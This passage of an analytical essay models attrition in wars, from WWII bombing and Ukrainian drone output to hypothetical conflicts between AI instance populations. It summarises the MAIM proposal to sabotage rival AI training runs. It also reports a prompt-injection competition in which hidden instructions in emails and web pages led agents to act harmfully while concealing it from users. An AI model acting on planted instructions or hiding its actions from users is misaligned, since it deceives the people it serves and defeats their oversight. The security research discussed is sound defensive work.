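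From autumn 1944, much heavier raids knocked out the steel industry and badly damaged the electricity supply. The Survey considered these effects significant but couldn't separate them from the other causes of Germany's collapse.

O'Brien, in *How the War was Won* (2015), takes a much more favourable view of air and sea power, arguing that they destroyed more than half of the Axis powers' equipment before it reached the battlefield. A VoxEU column on the book divides these losses into three kinds. Some weapons were never built because the factories couldn't get raw materials. Bombing destroyed others during production, or destroyed the factories that would have made them. The rest were lost on the way to the front, often because inexperienced pilots crashed or new aircraft had hidden flaws.

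The column agrees with the Survey that bombing individual factories was less effective than its supporters had hoped, but gives more credit to attacks on the movement of goods. By 1943, the Axis were losing as many aircraft on the way to the front as in combat, and Japan's losses outside combat were at times twice its losses in battle. By contrast, the German armour lost in the battle of Kursk was about 0.2% of a year's output.

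These figures are weaker than the Survey's in one respect, because counting weapons that were never built requires an estimate of what Germany and Japan would otherwise have produced. The column reports that bombing left German aircraft output 10% below expectations in late 1943, but an overly optimistic production plan could also explain some of that gap.

Harrison (2015), reviewing the book in *World War II*, accepts much of the argument but thinks O'Brien may take it too far. Germany lost little equipment at Stalingrad compared with its annual output, but it also lost 800,000 men and a great deal of territory. Factories and airfields need territory, and Germany wasn't disarmed until infantry occupied it. If the Soviet Union had been defeated, the war at sea and in the air would have become much harder.

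Harrison proposes that each country divided its effort until another unit of spending would have been equally useful everywhere. If so, no single theatre decided the war. About 83% of Japan's arms production went to aircraft and ships, compared with 33% of the Soviet Union's, because the two countries had different aims and circumstances. Dividing effort in this way is the opposite of Isaacs's all-or-nothing solution, and it makes sense if returns diminish.

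The disagreement continues. *Airpower Was Decisive* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) presents the same Survey as evidence for air power. The magazine's other article on the subject, *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*, puts the cost of American heavy bombers at $9.2 billion, or 5% of the country's arms spending. Because that share is modest, the bombers didn't need to win the war alone to be worth the money.

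A good fit between an attrition model and a war doesn't settle the question either. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2023) applies the fixed-rate equations to the Pacific War and finds that they reproduce both sides' shipping losses well. But the model assumes that neither country ever loses productive capacity, so it can't show how much attacks reduced Japan's output.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

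The best-known proposal to attack AI's sources is meant to prevent a conflict. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They argue that if one country tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals, or AI that it can't control, those rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none has much reason to start such a project.

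They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage would begin with spying and could escalate to secret interference with training, open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems and, if those failed, missile strikes on data centres.

Sabotaging a training run is meant to delay it, and the length of the delay depends on what survives the attack. Suppose a run needs 90 days of training, saboteurs stop it every 60 days on average, and each repair takes 30 days (all invented figures). If the developer saves the partly trained weights every week, the run takes about 143 days on average, according to the formula used earlier for interrupted tasks. If each attack also ruins all the saved copies, the average rises to about 313 days. Secretly corrupting the weights or the training data may therefore do more harm than an explosion,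 since the developer might save the corrupted version for weeks without noticing.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that protecting data centres by building them underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could attack during construction. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The drone strikes of 2026 support their view that data centres above ground are vulnerable.

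Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of threat, develop better cyberattacks so they don't need missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. They acknowledge that deterrence works only if rational governments control the dangerous projects, which is one reason they want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

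Secrecy is in some tension with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often fail unpredictably, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a government that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary bug has no reason to abandon its project. The threat therefore has to be public even if the attack is secret, and rivals have to believe the attack would work. The bombing of Germany is a reason for caution about that belief, because airmen had been confident of their accuracy before they tested it in war.

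Attackers might also hit data centres that only serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections, possibly by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. Inspections would help, but a developer can move training onto hardware it normally uses to serve customers. A rival that wanted to stop the project permanently might then have to attack those data centres as well.

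The proposal also depends on striking before training ends. While a model is in training, its most advanced weights may exist in only a few places, and destroying or corrupting them sets the project back. Once training is finished, the owner can store copies elsewhere, and the same attack destroys only hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and want governments to use the delay to agree on how to verify what each side is building.

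## Losses that restarting does not repair

The restart equations assume that a fresh copy can make up for any loss. That assumption fits a program that an opponent has only shut down, but a fight between AI populations can also cause other losses, some of which last far longer than ten minutes.

### Flaws that every copy shares

A restarted instance loads the same weights as before, including any flaw that let Y disable the last copy. Suppose Y finds such a flaw and uses it to disable 80% of X's 10,000 instances, and X needs 48 hours to fix it. Any affected copy that X restarts in the meantime fails again, so X loses 8,000 × 48 = 384,000 instance-hours. In an ordinary loss with a ten-minute restart, X loses a sixth of an instance-hour, so this one flaw does as much damage as about 2.3 million ordinary losses. In the earlier stalemate with ten-minute restarts, X took three weeks to suffer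 that many losses.

In the equations, x drops suddenly, and the ceiling K then stays at 2,000 until X has a fix. The restart rate r still applies to those 2,000 places, but Y is at full strength and holds X to about 1,175 running instances. If the flaw disabled more than about 92% of X's places, Y could hold X at zero for all 48 hours.

An attack that works on one copy of a model doesn't always work on another. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people hid instructions in the emails, web pages and code that AI agents read. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. But an attacker can try again, and if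 each try had an independent 50% chance of disabling each copy, two tries would disable 75% of a fleet and three would disable 88%.

The competition also suggests that "disabled" may be too mild a word. A successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful, and usually also had to hide this from the user. An instance that works for Y while appearing to work for X reduces x and adds to y, and X may not notice for a long time.

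X could protect itself by running several different models. If it divides its instances equally among five, and Y has an independent 10% chance of finding a disabling flaw in each, Y's chance of being able to disable everything falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. Y's chance of finding at least one flaw rises to 41%, but X could withstand one flaw because it would keep about 7,200 instances running with a fifth of its places disabled.

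*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a model to estimate how much money an operator needs to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. The operator needs $2,245 for a single agent. For a fleet of 256 agents, it needs $153 per agent if they are independent, but $782 per agent if they all share one base model.

Real models do not fail independently, though. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable, had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5. A mixed fleet would therefore limit the damage from a crude attack, but an attack good enough to beat its best model would probably disable many of the others. Forty-four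 is a small sample, and contestants could see more of each agent's conversation than a real attacker normally could. Successful attacks also transferred well in an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of variety more directly, by estimating how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. Breaking all eight models in a group from five developers took 5.4 attacks on average. A less varied group of six, five of them from the Qwen family, took 3.3. The researchers then trained every model in each group on the outputs of the same two stronger models, a common way to improve a model cheaply, and the averages fell to 3.8 and 1.7. Models with different names and developers can therefore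 still share weaknesses if they were trained on the same models' outputs.

Studies of ordinary mistakes also find that AI-written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 programs from one specification and ran a million tests on each. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such tests. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), votes among programs by different models achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and votes among programs by a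 single model achieved less than 30%.

Some of this agreement may come from hard questions rather than shared flaws, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, but a surprising event would make any forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) partly allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer to each question. Among its 38 models, the least similar pairs had about half as much shared failure as the most similar, but still more than chance would produce. The cause hardly matters to Y, because Y can use any input that defeats all of X's models.

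However, copies can share a repair as well as a flaw. X might block the harmful input within an hour, well before it can retrain the model, and apply that fix to each instance as it restarts. X would then lose 8,000 instance-hours to the attack, equal to about ten hours of ordinary losses in the stalemate. Even a 48-hour outage might not matter much in a long war over hardware. In the fast server war, where X destroys 6,000 of Y's servers a day at first, such an outage would save Y about 9,600 of its 400,000 servers, and X would still win.

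This assumes that Y doesn't use those two days to capture X's servers or erase its weights. X may also have trouble finding the flaw if it relies on its own instances. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that writes, defends and tests the same software has the same blind spots in each job.

### Machines that a factory has to replace

A drone can reload its software in minutes, but if the drone itself is destroyed, a factory has to build another. For destroyed machines, the constant p from the fixed-rate equations, which is the number of machines delivered per day, replaces the restart term r(K − x).

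In the January 2026 RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues consider whether AI will favour large numbers of cheap machines. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes their example of 300 excellent aircraft, with a nine-to-one advantage in lethality, against 950 cheaper ones. Under the square law, the better aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the cheaper ones have 950² = 902,500, so the cheaper side wins with about 304 aircraft left.

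It has only a small margin, since 900 aircraft would have produced a draw. The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet fighter faced the American P-51D. The RAND team thinks this is probably about the largest quality advantage a side could have against a sophisticated opponent.

The result also depends heavily on the square law. ScienceBlog says the better aircraft can kill nine opponents for each one lost, but under the square law that is true only when the two sides have equal numbers. In this battle they kill 646 and lose 300, or about two for one. If they killed nine for one throughout, the linear law would apply, and they would win with about 194 aircraft left. The cheaper side wins only if strength grows with at least the 1.9th power of numbers. Osipov's power of 3/2 would give the 300 a comfortable victory. Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat doesn't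 follow a square law, so the example illustrates the law well but is a doubtful forecast of an air battle.

Price makes the choice between the square and linear laws even more important. The RAND team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. For the price of 300 J-20s, a country could buy 1,410 of the robotic fighters. To justify its price, the J-20 would have to be 4.7² ≈ 22 times as effective under the square law, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law. A ninefold advantage would therefore justify the price under the linear law but not under the square law.

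Burdette and colleagues recommend that the US military use AI for both mass and deception, but these aims may conflict. They expect AI to get better at hiding forces among decoys and false signals. If both sides hide well enough that neither can aim, the linear law applies and mass loses much of its extra value.

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how many cheap machines a country can make. President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Ukraine is expected to make 6 to 7 million FPV drones this year, which are small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, while the Pentagon plans to order fewer than 200,000 by February (Zakharchenko, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*, 2026). Ukraine makes far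 fewer of the larger, long-range drones, about 300 a day, and plans to make 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

Production can also grow quickly during a war. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to Ukraine's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025. The headline is misleading because the ministry was counting deliveries rather than production. Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year and makes missiles as fast as it fires them, according to Ukrainian intelligence reports cited in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026).

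Losses are also high. Ukraine shot down a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August, according to Vivdych (2026). Nearly all these figures come from one of the two governments at war, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

Most attack drones also destroy themselves when they hit a target, so a drone force shrinks through use even if the enemy never fires. Morse and Kimball's equations include these operational losses as the rate g. If production is p and enemy fire is negligible, the force settles at p/g. With production of 10 million drones a year and an average of 30 days between delivery and use (an invented figure), that is about 820,000 drones. If production stopped, more than half would be gone within a month. The source of new units therefore matters much sooner in a drone war than in a war between fleets of long-lived ships.

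Better software can partly make up for a shortage of physical machines. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes are still not very precise. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. For single-use drones, a fivefold increase in that share has about the same effect as a fivefold increase in production, but in the equations the increase in share raises b and does not change p.

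Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think that large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States defeat an enemy with a bigger force, but they see many obstacles. To produce autonomous drones in bulk, American factories would need substitutes for Chinese components. Those substitutes don't exist yet, and Steckler is particularly worried that a major war might not leave time to develop them.

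### People, territory and access

Steckler reports that every unmanned system in Ukraine still requires at least one human pilot, and many require a crew. If a side has 100,000 drones but only 20,000 pilots, who each fly one drone at a time, its ceiling K is 20,000. It can't copy pilots, but it can raise K by training more of them or by making drones more autonomous.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) counts 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones from January to 25 October, or about 1,000 a day. The ministry bases this count on videos of each hit, but it is a party to the war, and some of the wounded will have returned to duty. For an army, these losses reduce x, and recruitment replaces them at rate p without bringing back the people who died.

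The equations have no term for civilians, such as patients who die when Y cuts the power to X's data centre and a nearby hospital also loses power. Those deaths could still end the war by making one side unwilling to continue.

Territory affects an AI population through its hardware. A side that loses the land under a data centre loses part of its compute stock C, and with it part of K. If it loses a chip factory, it adds fewer servers per day. Renting compute abroad may make up for both losses, but it does not help the people who lived on the lost land.

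Land may also be the aim of the war, in which case the number of units destroyed is a poor measure of success. Steckler cites a US official who said AI raised the number of targets the military processed each day from fewer than 100 to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, but he judges that the bombing struggled to produce favourable results. AI helped the military destroy targets faster, but destroying them did not decide the war.

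Lost access is easier to overlook. An instance that attacks Y's computers needs a way in, such as a stolen password or an unpatched security hole. If Y changes the password and closes the hole, a restarted copy is as skilled as before but can no longer get in that way.

Losing access reduces b. If X loses all access to Y's machines in the earlier stalemate while Y keeps its access to X's, X's number of running instances falls only from 9,231 to 9,167, and Y's rises to 10,000. X looks almost as strong as before, although it can no longer harm Y.

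X might find another way in, and a good log of the first break-in would help. Ten thousand skilled instances could search at the same time, but how long they would need depends on Y's defences, which the restart rate r does not measure.

### Conflicts that end early

Even quick restarts make little difference if the conflict ends before they take effect. With no further losses, restarting at rate r refills a share 1 − e^(−rt) of the empty places in time t. If restarts take an average of ten minutes, that share is about 10% after one minute, 39% after five and 63% after ten. In a one-minute fight, the restart term has little effect, and the model is close to the original Lanchester model.

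A shared flaw is also much more dangerous in a short conflict. If the flaw disables X's instances and X needs 48 hours to fix it, X can't get them back before a one-day fight ends.

A war fought with physical machines can last months and still count as short. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reports that Russia makes 2,000 jet-powered attack drones a month and holds about 10,000 older ones with piston engines. In a week-long war, its factories would add fewer than 500 drones to that stock, and they would need five months to make as many as it already holds. A country that expects a short war therefore has to build up its stock beforehand.

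After a short defeat, X still has its weights and probably most of its hardware, so it could start fighting again. A quick victory lasts only if Y uses it to do something X can't reverse, or if X decides continuing isn't worth it. Bellany's evidence that major wars tend to outlast expectations is another reason not to count on a quick end.

X can also prepare by keeping some instances running where Y can't reach them. These can act at once, so they add to X's starting numbers instead of depending on r, but their compute can't do other work while they wait. If the reserve runs a different model from the main force, it is also more likely to survive a flaw that disables everything else.
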